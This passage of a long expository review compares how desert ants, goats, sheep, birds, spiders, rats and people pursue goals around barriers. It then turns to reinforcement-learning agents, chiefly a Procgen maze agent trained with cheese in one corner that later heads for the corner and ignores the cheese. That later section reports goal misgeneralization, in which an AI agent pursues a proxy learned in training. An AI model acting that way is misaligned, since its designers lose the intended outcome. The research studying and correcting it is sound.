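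The ants went back to the end of their home vector. If they had updated their estimate of where they were, they should have kept searching where the cylinders had been. During the next five minutes, 19.9 percent of their path lay in a square around the end of the vector and 14.3 percent in an equal square where the cylinders had been. In tests where no cylinders ever appeared, the figures were 18.7 and 13.4 percent. Knaden and Wehner found no effect of the minute the ants had spent among the cylinders.

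Knaden and Wehner considered their test stronger than the earlier one with the L-shaped channel, which had not shown that ants used the landmarks near the feeder to tell where they were. In their test, the ants' concentrated search left little doubt that they had recognized the arrangement of landmarks.

#### Local vectors

A familiar landmark can also trigger a *local vector*, a habitual compass direction, sometimes with a distance, that an ant follows on one part of a route. Unlike the home vector, or global vector, which depends on the whole trip, a local vector depends only on having reached that landmark.

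Collett, Collett and Wehner (2001), in *The guidance of desert ants by extended landmarks*, put a 10 m cloth barrier between a nest and a feeder. The ants learned to walk around its southern end and then turn toward the nest. The experimenters then tested them on a field with a similar barrier, which was sometimes turned clockwise by 22 or 45 degrees. An ant steering only by compass should have left the end of the barrier in the usual direction, while one steering only by the look of the barrier should have changed direction by the same angle as the barrier. The table gives the average direction, measured clockwise from the usual line from the end of the barrier to the nest.

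| Barrier turned by | Ants caught near the nest | Ants caught at the feeder |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5° | not reported |
| 22° | 26° | 8° |
| 45° | 42° | 17° |

Ants caught near the nest, which had used up their home vectors, followed the barrier almost completely. Ants caught at the feeder took a course between the two predictions, so some compass direction also affected them.

This might have been the home vector, but Collett and colleagues thought a local vector more likely. At the original site, they had carried some ants from the feeder to a point near the end of the barrier. Given where these ants started, following the home vector should have turned their course about 12 degrees from that of ants that walked the whole way, but the difference was less than 3 degrees. The evidence is fairly modest, with six ants in one group and 11 in the other. If it is right, an ant rounding the barrier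 was doing what it usually did at that point rather than, strictly speaking, heading for the nest. Collett and colleagues suggest that ants follow such a habit more readily when it roughly agrees with the home vector, which would explain why the compass had so little effect on ants caught near the nest.

#### Unfamiliar surroundings

*Melophorus bagoti*, a desert ant of central Australia, lives among grass tussocks, bushes and trees. When experimenters release it somewhere unfamiliar, it often begins searching well before it reaches the fictive nest.

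Schwarz, Wystrach and Cheng (2017), in *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience*, compared ants on their first visit to a feeder 8 m from the nest with ants that had used the route for two days. At a distant site, the first-time visitors ran about 80 percent of the home vector and the experienced ants only about 40 percent. These figures are probably somewhat high, because they are based on the farthest point each ant reached in its first 10 m of walking. Practice on the route made the ants rely less on the vector. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that as ants learn the views along their route, they get better at noticing views that don't belong to it.

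In channels that hide the surroundings, both species walk the full distance, at least up to 12 m, so poor distance measurement alone does not explain the difference between them. To compare them on similar ground, experimenters found an *M. bagoti* colony on an open field for hot-air balloons near Alice Springs and put the feeder 10 m from the nest. Even when nobody moved the ants before they started home, 16 of 18 began to search before they reached the nest, compared with two of 20 *C. fortis* on a Tunisian salt pan. When experimenters moved *M. bagoti* ants to a part of the field without landmarks, the ants stopped 16 percent short on average, while *C. fortis* ran the whole distance.

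The colony had been on the balloon field for at least three years, much longer than a forager lives, so growing up in cluttered terrain can't explain the difference. A line of trees surrounded the field, so the match was not perfect. Experience also matters in *C. fortis*, since ants that had learned to walk home between two rows of black cylinders stopped early when the cylinders were missing.

### A goal, or a quantity to reduce to zero?

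The displaced ant may have a goal, the nest, and a false estimate of its own position. Or it may have only a stored home vector and a tendency to walk in whatever direction shortens that vector.

The straight run, however accurate, can't show whether an ant is heading for the nest or reducing its stored home vector to zero, because both predict the same run. If an ant believes it is 10 m south of the nest, heading for the nest means walking 10 m north, and so does reducing a vector of 10 m north to zero. This holds whether the experimenter changes the ant's location, its legs or the number of times it has walked home, and it would also hold for an artificial agent moved mid-episode.

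The search is more informative. After reaching the fictive nest, where the vector is zero, the ant keeps walking away from that point in ever larger loops, which makes the vector grow again. If its only goal were to reduce the vector to zero, it would stop there. In a version of the open-jaw experiment with a 10 m displacement, ants searched for half an hour or more. The search normally ends when the ant gets into the nest.

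Adding a rule such as "if the vector is zero and you are not in the nest, walk in loops" lets the second interpretation explain the basic search without treating the nest as a goal. It needs further rules to explain why the loops are wider after a long trip, why they are lopsided after open-jaw training, and why the ant stops searching when the nest's landmarks appear. None of these rules is implausible for an insect, and the last two involve learning. But they all make the ant more likely to find its nest, and each added rule makes "it just runs down a number" a less accurate description of what the ant does.

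The landmark tests count against the first interpretation. An animal with a single estimate of its position should revise it when it recognizes the surroundings of its nest, and should not return to the old estimate once the landmarks are gone. Hamsters apparently do revise it, since Knaden and Wehner cite an experiment in which a brief view of learned landmarks reset the hamsters' path integration. Their own ants used the landmarks to choose where to search but did not change their home vector, which looks more like two separate systems controlling behavior at different times.

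One can reasonably defend the single estimate for the 2005 experiment, because cylinders that appear from nowhere and vanish after a minute are poor evidence, and an ant does well to trust its vector more. This defense is much less convincing for ants released at the real nest entrance, where everything was in its usual place. It would work there only if nothing outside the nest could change the ant's estimate of its position, but such an estimate would barely differ from a stored quantity.

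Neither interpretation alone explains the behavior of displaced *C. fortis*. A displaced ant first follows its stored home vector, even when better information is immediately available, and continues until it finds the nest.

*M. bagoti* doesn't fit even this account. When Schwarz and colleagues' ants stopped short of the fictive nest, part of their home vector should have remained. Their searches should then have drifted toward the fictive nest, whether the ants thought the nest was still some meters ahead or only had a quantity left to reduce. Instead, the searches stayed centered near where the ants had stopped. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the ants may have acquired a second vector that cancels part of the first, or that the zero point had moved, but nobody had yet tested either idea.

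## Detour tasks: reaching a goal around a barrier

A home vector or a beacon gives an animal the direction of its goal, but the direction is little help when a fence is in the way. In a detour task, an obstacle blocks the direct or usual route, and the animal has to leave that route to reach the goal. Whether success shows that the animal was pursuing the goal, and not just repeating a movement, depends on the task, and researchers use "detour" for at least three different ones.

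### Three tasks with one name

In the first task, the goal is behind a see-through barrier. The Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler put food behind wire fences and watched how chimpanzees, dogs and chickens tried to reach it. The animals didn't have to remember where the food was, but they had to turn away from it to get around the fence. The chimpanzees and dogs usually managed this, while the chickens often tried to go straight through.

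In the second task, the animal sees the goal at the start and loses sight of it on the way, usually because opaque walls block its view. It then has to remember something about where the goal was or how to get there, and in most versions it also has to choose between routes.

Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, reviewed these two tasks, which researchers have used in at least 127 studies of at least 96 species. The third task falls outside their review because the animal can't see the goal from the start. It takes place in a maze where the animal already knows several routes to the food, and the experimenter blocks one of them. To choose well, the animal needs to know which of the other routes the block has also closed. (In the sunburst maze, by contrast, the rats had never used any of the paths on offer.)

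### A fence with a gap at one end

In *Goats show higher behavioural flexibility than sheep in a spatial detour task*, Raoult, Osthaus and colleagues (2021) tested 21 goats and 28 sheep on a version of the first task. A straight fence crossed the middle of a 5.3 by 7 m pen, with a gap at one end. The animal started on one side, and a familiar person waited on the other with a little food. After one to four runs, the experimenters moved the gap to the opposite end and gave each animal four more runs. A run counted as correct if the animal walked toward the gap without first straying into the other half of the pen.

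| Run | Goats correct | Sheep correct |
|---|---|---|
| First gap, run 1 | 21 of 21 | 17 of 28 |
| First gap, run 2 | 16 of 16 | 19 of 21 |
| First gap, run 3 | 10 of 11 | 14 of 14 |
| First gap, run 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Moved gap, run 1 | 9 of 21 | 5 of 28 |
| Moved gap, run 2 | 16 of 21 | 12 of 28 |
| Moved gap, run 3 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 28 |
| Moved gap, run 4 | 21 of 21 | 24 of 28 |

On the first run after the change, 23 of the 28 sheep headed for the end where the gap used to be, although the new gap was clearly visible. The food was still on the far side of the fence, and nothing suggests that the sheep had stopped wanting it, so their mistake was about the route. The test doesn't show whether they were repeating a movement or returning to the old gap's location, because from the unchanged starting point both would take them to the same end of the fence.

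A few runs were enough to produce this error. Accuracy fell significantly in sheep that had used the first gap two, three or four times, but not in those that had used it once. Accuracy could not fall as far in the sheep that had used it once, however, because many sheep went wrong on their first run.

Raoult and colleagues suggest that goats adapt faster because they browse on scattered plants, while sheep graze on food that is more evenly spread. But other differences between the two groups could have contributed. The goats were 3 to 17 years old and ran on grass for dried pasta, while the sheep were all females less than a year old and ran on concrete for a cereal mixture.

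Longer practice can make a detour very persistent. Over a century ago, Thorndike found that chickens that had taken a roundabout path 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut when he opened one. An observer who saw only those later runs might think the chickens didn't know where the goal was, or didn't care how soon they reached it.

### When the food is too attractive

An animal may also fail at a barrier because it lacks *inhibition*, the ability to stop itself from going straight for the food. Kabadayi and colleagues cite evidence that many animals, including cats, chickens, dogs, mice and human infants, do better when the barrier is opaque than when it is transparent but otherwise identical. Detours also tend to get easier as the goal gets farther away. If the animals failed because they lacked a goal, we would not expect them to fail most when the goal is close and easy to see.

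A brain-lesion experiment also supports this interpretation. Marmosets with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, did poorly at reaching around a transparent box. They overcame this difficulty after extensive training with an otherwise identical opaque box.

An animal that has never encountered clear plastic may not know that it is solid, so it may walk into a transparent barrier out of ignorance rather than a lack of self-control. Researchers usually address this by giving animals experience with transparent objects before the test.

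The animal may also see the barrier but not treat it as a reason to stop. Dewulf, Garcia-Co and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do ecological valid stop signals aid detour performance?*, a registered report, for which reviewers approve the hypotheses and methods before data collection. They divide inhibition into detecting a signal to stop, selecting a response and carrying it out. If birds differ in the first of these steps, changing the look of the barrier should change their performance.

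Two earlier studies had suggested that the orientation of a barrier's bars affects how easily birds get around it. Chicks took longer to get around vertical bars than horizontal ones, perhaps because their ancestors lived among tall grass that a bird can push through. Young gulls had more trouble with horizontal bars, and one explanation was that they treat the upright plants of sand dunes as impassable. Dewulf and colleagues tested 60 chickens, 60 herring gulls, 60 canaries and 58 quails, with three trials at each type of barrier. They scaled the apparatus to the birds' leg length and measured beforehand how quickly each bird went to food with no barrier in the way.

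The species did not perform better with the type of bar that was supposed to suit them. All four learned over the three trials. They spent less time at the barrier, and all except the gulls also got around it faster.

The individual trials show that it is hard to infer an animal's goal from a direct approach. The 238 birds made 1,428 test runs. In 483 runs, the bird went around the barrier without first entering the zone in front of it. In about 925, roughly two-thirds of the total, the bird entered that zone first and then went around. In only 20 did it approach the barrier and never get past it.

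Dewulf and colleagues left out birds that neither approached the barrier nor went around it, since these were probably frightened or uninterested in the food. Half of the 147 gulls dropped out, either for this reason or because they hadn't visited the food bowl by the end of the practice days. Lukas (2025), who assessed the study as editor, asked in *What is the role of sensory perception in cognitive task performance?* whether the birds might only seem to improve because slow ones dropped out along the way. That can't be the explanation if, as the published methods state, the analysis left out all data from excluded birds. The results still apply only to birds calm enough to finish.

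### Choosing a route before the goal disappears

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders, often making long detours to reach a good position for an attack. *Extended spider cognition* describes how *Portia fimbriata* watches a motionless spider in its web from a distance and then takes a roundabout path to a point above it, often losing sight of the prey on the way.

Tarsitano and Jackson tested this behavior in the laboratory in the 1990s. In a test that *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes, the spider starts on a pedestal with two trays in view, one of which contains prey. It can reach each tray only by climbing a bent metal rod that rises from the ground. The spider scans its surroundings from the pedestal, then climbs down to the ground, where it can no longer see the prey. It still walks to the rod that leads to the prey, even if this means setting off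 in the opposite direction.

In a later test, Cross and Jackson took more care to prevent a direct approach. *Arthropod Intelligence?* explains that the spider stood on a tower from which it could see lures made from prey spiders in one place and dead leaves of similar size in another. The tower and walkways stood in a shallow pan of water, which *Portia* avoids. To stay dry, the spider had to climb down and walk directly away from the lures before it could approach them.

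*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports the same result in 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders. Each spider could see two raised paths with several bends, one leading to a box with a dead spider and the other to an empty box. After climbing down to where they could neither see nor smell the prey, the great majority chose the correct path, and the preference was statistically significant in every species.

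These spiders can't have been approaching a beacon, since the prey was out of sight when they chose a path. A fixed turn doesn't explain the result either, provided the experimenters varied which side the prey was on. But a spider could succeed without remembering where the prey was. If it had traced the path back from the prey with its eyes while it was on the tower, it would only need to remember where the path began and then follow it to the end. The spiders did seem intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down.

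Octopuses have taken a simpler test of the same kind. An octopus saw food behind a barrier, entered an opaque corridor and chose between two openings at the far end. It chose correctly in about three out of four trials, compared with half expected by chance.

### Getting around without a plan

An animal can get around a barrier by accident. It bumps into the fence, wanders off, reaches the end and sees a clear path to the food. Köhler thought an observer could tell from the animal's path whether this had happened. An animal that has understood the problem goes around in one smooth movement, while one that succeeds by luck zigzags in front of the fence and moves smoothly only once it has seen the food from beyond the edge.

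With practice, accidents of this kind can turn into reliable detours. In 1938 Hull explained the improvement as a competition between habits. Suppose the tendency to go straight has a strength of 10, the tendency to go around the left end has a strength of 6, and each collision with the fence reduces the first by 1. After the fifth collision the detour is the stronger habit, and the animal takes it. On this account, the animal does not need to know how the fence and the food are arranged. The account does not easily explain animals that succeed on their first trial or improve abruptly after one success.

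For this reason, the first trial is usually the most informative, but only if the animal hasn't practiced detours elsewhere. An animal that grew up among fences may have learned to walk along an obstacle until it ends. Similarly, a software agent that has met walls in all its training mazes has practiced detours, while one trained in side-scrolling levels may never have had to turn back.

Following an edge can also lead to the goal when the goal is out of sight. In a test with chicks, each bird saw its goal through a barrier, then turned away from the goal and chose among four compartments, two of which led to it. Walker and Miglino gave the same problem to robots that had no map and no internal record of the goal's position. The robots relied on sensory feedback and the physical layout of the box, and 22 of 24 chose a correct compartment. Kabadayi and colleagues point out that this shows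 the problem can be solved without remembering the goal's position, but not how chicks solve it.

### A block on a known route

Tolman and Honzik's 1930 experiment, "Insight" in rats, is the classic example of the third task. Their maze had a short, a medium and a long route to the food. The short and medium routes shared a final stretch. The rats knew all three routes and preferred the shorter ones.

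Tolman and Honzik could block the short route in either of two places. A block before the point where the short and medium routes joined left the medium route open, and that was then the best choice. If the block was in the stretch the two routes shared, it closed both and left only the long route. Tolman and Honzik reported that rats that ran into a block in the shared stretch mostly went back and took the long route without trying the medium one first. They called this insight because the rats had apparently worked out that one block had closed two routes.

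Comparing the two block positions is essential because a rat that always switched to the long route after a failure would look insightful when the block was in the shared stretch, but would choose wrongly when the block came earlier. Earlier experience also matters, because a rat that had already found the medium route closed after meeting a block in the shared stretch could simply have learned to take the long route next.

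Some later experiments reproduced this result and others didn't. As with a failed shortcut in the sunburst maze, a wrong choice here doesn't rule out that the rat has a goal, because it may not have registered that the two routes share a stretch.

### How three algorithms respond to a new wall

How an animal responds to a blocked route depends on what it learned while the route was open. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) compared rats and people with three reinforcement-learning algorithms that differ in what they learn.

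Suppose an agent is three steps west of a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of its location is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A wall then appears, and the shortest way around takes nine steps. The true value drops to 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the best first step may now be west, away from the reward.

A *model-free* agent stores a score Q(s, a) for taking action a at location s. It has no record of how locations are connected. After each step, it moves the score toward the reward it received plus the discounted score of the best action at the next location, s′:

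Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available at s′. The agents in this study also passed part of each correction back to recently visited locations. When the wall appears, the stored scores still favor the old route. The scores change only as the agent tries actions and finds that they no longer lead to the reward, so the agent tends to linger near the wall.

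A *model-based* agent stores a map and plans with it. In this study, the map recorded which sections of floor were present or missing. At each step, the agent corrected the entries for adjacent sections, and a search algorithm found the shortest route to the goal on the corrected map. Such an agent can change its route as soon as it reaches the wall, but its new route may run into another part of the wall because at first it knows only the part beside it.

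An agent with a *successor representation* stores predictions about where it will go. For each location s, it keeps an estimate M(s, s′) of how often it will visit every other location s′, with later visits counting for less. If T contains the probabilities of moving from each location to each other location in one step, then

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

where I, the identity matrix, counts the agent's present location. The agent stores the reward R(s′) at each location separately and combines the two to get a value:

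V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

If the food moves, the agent only has to update R, which changes all the values at once. If a wall appears, R is still correct, but M still contains predictions of walking through the wall. The agent has to correct these by moving around, although it doesn't need to search through possible routes before each step.

These definitions lead to different predictions for Tolman and Honzik's maze. Suppose an agent has just found the shared stretch blocked and gone back to the start. A model-based agent removes that stretch from its map and takes the long route. A model-free agent has lowered its scores along the short route, but its scores for the medium route are unchanged, so it tries that next. A basic successor agent also tries the medium route, because its predictions for that route still include passing through the shared stretch. An agent could avoid this mistake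 by updating its predictions without walking the route again. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes several ways to build model-based computation on a successor representation.

### Rats, people and agents in the same maze

De Cothi and colleagues built a square maze from a 10 by 10 grid of removable floor sections. The rats' version measured 2 by 2 m and stood 50 cm above the ground. One section, the goal, gave chocolate milk if the rat waited there for five seconds. All sections looked alike, and a black sheet on one side was the only landmark. The experimenters rotated the sheet and the goal together between sessions so the rats couldn't rely on anything else in the room. People explored a virtual copy in which fog hid all but the nearest sections.

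Nine rats and 18 people first learned to reach the goal with every maze section in place. The experimenters then removed sections to create gaps that blocked the direct route. Everyone faced the same 25 layouts, with ten trials on each, every one from a different starting place and limited to 45 seconds. The agents started with the best possible policy for the complete maze and were then tested on the same layouts.

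To compare the algorithms, de Cothi and colleagues made each agent follow the path that a rat or person had taken. At every step, they used the agent's stored values to calculate the probability of the next move on that path. The algorithm that gives the whole path the highest probability fits best.

| | People | Rats |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that the successor agent fitted best | 70% | 60% |
| Log-likelihood advantage of successor over model-based | 538.2 | 225.2 |
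| Log-likelihood advantage of successor over model-free | 1,911.1 | 842.0 |

The successor agent's advantage over the model-based agent was consistent across individuals but small on any one trial. On average, the successor agent assigned the observed path a probability about 13 percent higher than the model-based agent did across 4,500 trials by people, and about 11 percent higher across 2,250 trials by rats.

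De Cothi and colleagues also let the agents choose their own paths, after training them on a particular rat's or person's behaviour on earlier layouts. The model-based agents reached the goal most often, more often than the rats did. The successor agents reached it less often, but their paths were closer to those of both species. On the first five trials of a new layout, though, people's paths were closer to the model-based agents', which suggests that people planned at first and later relied more on what they had learned. The model-free agents' paths matched least well, and the match got worse over the ten trials because later starting points required longer and more winding routes.

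This doesn't prove that rats store a successor representation. The agents always had their exact location, while the rats had to work theirs out from the black sheet. The agents explored at random and optimized only for reaching the goal quickly. Rats also groom, and may prefer safer routes along the edge. The layouts included dead ends that are especially hard for a model-free agent, and de Cothi and colleagues acknowledge that other layouts might suit it better.

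The model-free agent's failure also shows that a failed detour reveals little about what an agent is heading for. On the complete maze, the agent followed a place strategy, going to one location from any starting point. When sections of floor disappeared, its scores were still highest for the steps that used to lead there, and it got stuck on the near side of the gap. Its place strategy on the complete maze shows that "model-free" does not mean the same as "response strategy", as *Spatial Representations in the Human Brain* also points out.

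## The maze agent that heads for the top-right corner

De Cothi and colleagues' agents each learned one goal in one maze, whereas Langosco and colleagues trained their corner-seeking agent on 100,000 different mazes. That agent could have been heading for a place or just moving up and right until it could go no farther.

### Training with the cheese in one corner

The test uses Procgen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels. In the maze game, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese, which can normally be anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. They trained the agent for 200 million time steps with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

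The researchers then put the cheese in random locations, and the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. They graph how often this happened but don't give a percentage. The graph also includes agents trained with the cheese placed randomly in a region at the corner, from 1 to 16 squares wide. Agents trained with wider regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because in a wider region the corner is only a rough guide to where the cheese is.

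The same kind of network can learn to approach a visible object. In a second experiment, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not reliably reach it by always heading to the same location or in the same direction. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 tests. The first agent's preference for the corner therefore probably came from its training rather than an inability to find objects.

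### Corner or cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied another maze agent from the same project, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. This agent had to look for the cheese near the corner, whereas an agent trained with the cheese always exactly in the corner could earn its reward just by going there. Consistent with this, the agents trained with the cheese in regions one and two squares wide did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

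Mini and colleagues ran their agent in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they call the *decision square*. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. It was more likely to do so when three distances were short:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
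- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Together these predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. Without the first distance, accuracy fell to 75.9 percent.

The effect of the third distance is odd because only the number of steps determines how soon the agent gets its reward. The effect suggests that cheese just behind a wall attracts the agent more than cheese that is the same number of steps away but farther across the image. When Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 networks, using fewer mazes for each, the effect was zero or reversed in four of them.

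The team's longer account, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes a run in which the agent was three squares north of the cheese and still went to the corner. It also describes the agent's goals as more than a combination of "get cheese" and "go to the top right". In some mazes the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner, and in others it stopped short of the corner.

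### Changing the network's activity

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network for a representation of the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network's activity consists of 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers whose positions roughly correspond to positions in the image. In 11 of these channels, high values appeared where the cheese was.

They then replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different location in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same location. Setting a single number in one channel to +5.5 often sent the agent toward the matching part of the maze, but this worked less well far from the usual route to the corner.

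In another experiment, the researchers measured how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted this difference throughout the run. The agent then mostly ignored the cheese. They also measured how the activity differed between two versions of a maze, one of which extended higher at the top right. Adding this difference made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there.

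These experiments are good evidence that the agent partly uses the cheese as a beacon. They provide less evidence about what the agent is doing when it goes to the corner.

A study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found channels near the output that seem to mean "go up" or "go right". When the "go up" channel was highly active at a decision square, the agent went up in about 95 percent of unfamiliar mazes, even though the cheese usually lay the other way. Setting this channel to zero raised the agent's success rate at finding cheese in the bottom-right corner of 15 by 15 mazes from 40 to 52 percent.

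This doesn't establish that the network uses a direction strategy, because a network heading for a place could also have a channel for "go up" near its output. The network has to choose between up, down, left and right at every step, whatever its goal.

### Adding mazes where the corner is wrong

Researchers later studied how many training mazes must have the cheese away from the corner before an agent learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a few may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of the mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may never correct it.

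Their alternative uses *regret*, the best possible expected reward in a maze minus the expected reward of the agent's policy there. During training, an adversary looks for mazes where regret is high. If the agent ignores the cheese, regret is high in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the agent trains more on those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum possible, its expected reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available mazes.

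They tested this on 15 by 15 mazes in which the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. Agents trained with ordinary random sampling kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of the training mazes, while 1 percent was enough with the regret-based methods. When mazes with the cheese elsewhere were too rare, the adversary had trouble finding them, so some of the regret-based methods failed too.

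In one analysis, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the agent in 122 mazes with the same walls and start but the cheese in different positions. This shows where the agent can find the cheese, but not whether, when it misses, it is heading for the top-right corner or has a habit of moving up and right.

### What the agent sees and can do

The agent in the original experiments sees the whole maze as a color image of 64 by 64 pixels. The underlying grid is 25 by 25 squares, and padding fills the space around smaller mazes. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The network is feedforward and receives one image at a time, so it cannot use path integration.

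The agent has five actions: up, right, down, left and do nothing. These are screen directions, so "up" moves the mouse up whichever way it was going before. An egocentric right turn would be a different action depending on the mouse's heading, and the network has no record of its last move, so the agent has no egocentric turn to repeat. Repeating a movement means moving in the same screen direction, which makes the response and direction strategies the same for this agent. They would be separate for agents like Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's, which could turn and step forward.

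If an experimenter tried to separate the movement command from the screen direction by rewiring the controls so that "up" moved the mouse right, the agent would probably get lost whichever strategy it was using, because it has only learned the normal controls.

### Why a corner is a difficult goal to test

With columns x and rows y numbered from 0 at the bottom left, the top-right corner of an n × n maze is at (n − 1, n − 1). An agent with a place strategy heads for that square from every starting point. So does an agent with a direction strategy that goes as far up and right as possible, because that square has the largest x + y.

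An agent that simply moved up or right whenever no wall blocked it would often get stuck in these mazes' dead ends. To explain the agent's success, the direction strategy must therefore involve finding a route to the reachable square that is farthest up and to the right.

"Place" is ambiguous here, as it was when Hamilton and colleagues moved the pool. The agent could be going to a fixed spot in the image or to the corner of the maze, wherever the maze is in the image. The table shows what each account predicts in several proposed tests, all without the cheese. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese in some of their experiments, and the agent still tended to move toward the top right, so removing it shouldn't by itself disrupt the agent's behavior.

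| Proposed probe | Fixed spot in the image | Corner of the maze | Up and right as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| New start inside the maze | top-right corner | top-right corner | top-right corner |
| Maze moved up and right in the image | a square inside the maze | top-right corner | top-right corner |
| Maze and start rotated by 180° | stays at top right | stays at top right | stays at top right |
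| Larger square maze around the old one | old corner, now inside | new corner | new corner |
| Passage leading up from the corner | old corner | old corner | end of the passage |
| Start at the end of that passage | old corner | old corner | stays at the end |
| Usual route blocked, another left open | top-right corner | top-right corner | top-right corner |

These tests would work best on an agent trained with the cheese exactly in the corner. The agent that Mini and colleagues studied had also learned to search the area near the corner, so it might wander there whichever of the three accounts is correct.

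#### A new start

If the agent failed from a new starting point, it might have learned only the squares along its usual routes. If it succeeded, any of the three accounts could be right.

Mini and colleagues have in effect run this test. They calculated the probability of each action with the mouse placed on each open square of a maze. Since the agent has no memory, this is equivalent to starting it from every square. In the maze they show, the agent went to the cheese when it was nearby and otherwise moved toward the top right.

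#### Moving the maze within the image

Suppose a 15 by 15 maze is in the middle of the 25 by 25 grid, with its top-right corner at (19, 19). The experimenter moves the maze four squares up and four squares right, so the corner is now at (23, 23) and (19, 19) is inside the maze. The square at (19, 19) should still be open because, according to the study of the "go up" channel, a square in these levels is always a corridor if both its coordinates within the maze are even.

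An agent that stops at (19, 19) is going to a fixed spot in the image. One that goes to (23, 23) may be going to the maze's corner or moving up and right.

Training may already have ruled out the simplest version of the image account. The mazes are squares with odd widths from 3 to 25. If the program centers the smaller ones, the corner appeared at 12 different points in the image during training, and an agent that always headed for the same point would often have failed. But the network could still have learned a separate point for each maze size. Moving a maze within the image without changing its size would test this.

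#### Rotation and mirroring

The walls are random, so they don't identify the corner where the cheese used to be. If the experimenter rotates a maze but keeps the usual start at the bottom left, the result is another random maze.

The agent goes to the top right even in mazes it has never seen, so memory of particular layouts can't be the main explanation. Rotating a training maze and its start by 180 degrees could still show whether the agent has memorized that maze. An agent that recognized the walls might go to the bottom left, where the old top-right corner now is. Mirroring a maze across the diagonal from the start to the top-right corner would swap up and right without moving the start or the corner. This could reveal a preference for one direction over the other, but would not distinguish between the three accounts.

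The study of the "go up" channel measured the channel's activity in two mazes, each shown in four orientations. Total activity was about 35 in the two images where the route to the cheese went up, and about 10 or less in the other six. The signal therefore depended on screen direction rather than the wall pattern. These measurements of internal activity don't show where the agent would have gone.

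#### Going beyond the corner

The experimenter could put the old maze in the lower left of a larger square maze, making the old corner an interior point. An agent that stopped there would have learned a fixed location. However, the agent has probably not learned a fixed distance from the start, because the training mazes varied in size and it had to go to the corner of each one. If it went to the new corner, either of the remaining accounts could explain its behavior.

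A better test keeps the old maze's outline and adds a narrow passage leading up from its top-right corner. An agent that has learned to go to the maze's corner should stop before the passage, while one that has learned to go as far up and right as possible should continue to the end. The passage needs to be long enough that normal variation in where the agent stops doesn't decide the result.

The experimenter could then start the mouse at the end of the passage. An agent heading for the old corner would have to move down, while one following the direction rule should stay where it is. Changing the starting square in an ordinary maze reveals little because no square lies above or to the right of the corner.

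Mini and colleagues compared two versions of a maze and report that a path to the extreme top right increased the agent's attraction to that corner. This is some evidence that the agent responds to how far the maze extends, but it doesn't show that the agent would pass an old corner to reach a new endpoint. Langosco and colleagues came closer to testing this in CoinRun, where they let an agent pass through the wall at the end of the level.

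#### Blocking the route

These mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two squares. Blocking the route to the corner would make the corner unreachable, so the experimenter would have to create a second route before blocking the original one.

All three accounts predict that the agent will take the second route. It can see the block from the start, and it practiced choosing a route through unfamiliar walls in every training maze. In training, it also had to move away from the corner whenever the route required it. Finding a way around the block is therefore weak evidence that the agent is pursuing a particular place.

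Closing off the corner completely might be more informative. Suppose the maze is 15 squares wide, with the corner at (14, 14), and the two best squares the agent can still reach are (8, 8) and (14, 4). The first is closer to the corner in a straight line, about 8.5 squares away rather than 10, but the second has the larger x + y, 18 rather than 16. An agent trying to get close to the corner should prefer (8, 8), while one following the direction rule should prefer (14, 4).

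This test depends on how one defines "close" and "up and right". An agent that uses a direction strategy but gives more weight to moving up might choose (8, 8). The training mazes also had no closed-off areas, so the agent might behave unpredictably.

### A worked example with 20 mazes

Suppose an experimenter adds the passage to 20 different mazes and records whether the agent stops at the old corner or goes to the end. The two accounts make these predictions, with invented error rates:

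| Account | Goes to the end | Stops at the old corner |
|---|---|---|
| Up and right as far as possible | 90% | 10% |
| Corner of the maze | 20% | 80% |

In an invented result, the agent goes to the end in 14 mazes and stops at the corner in six. If the runs are independent, the likelihood ratio in favor of the direction account is

(0.9 / 0.2)¹⁴ × (0.1 / 0.8)⁶ ≈ 5,300

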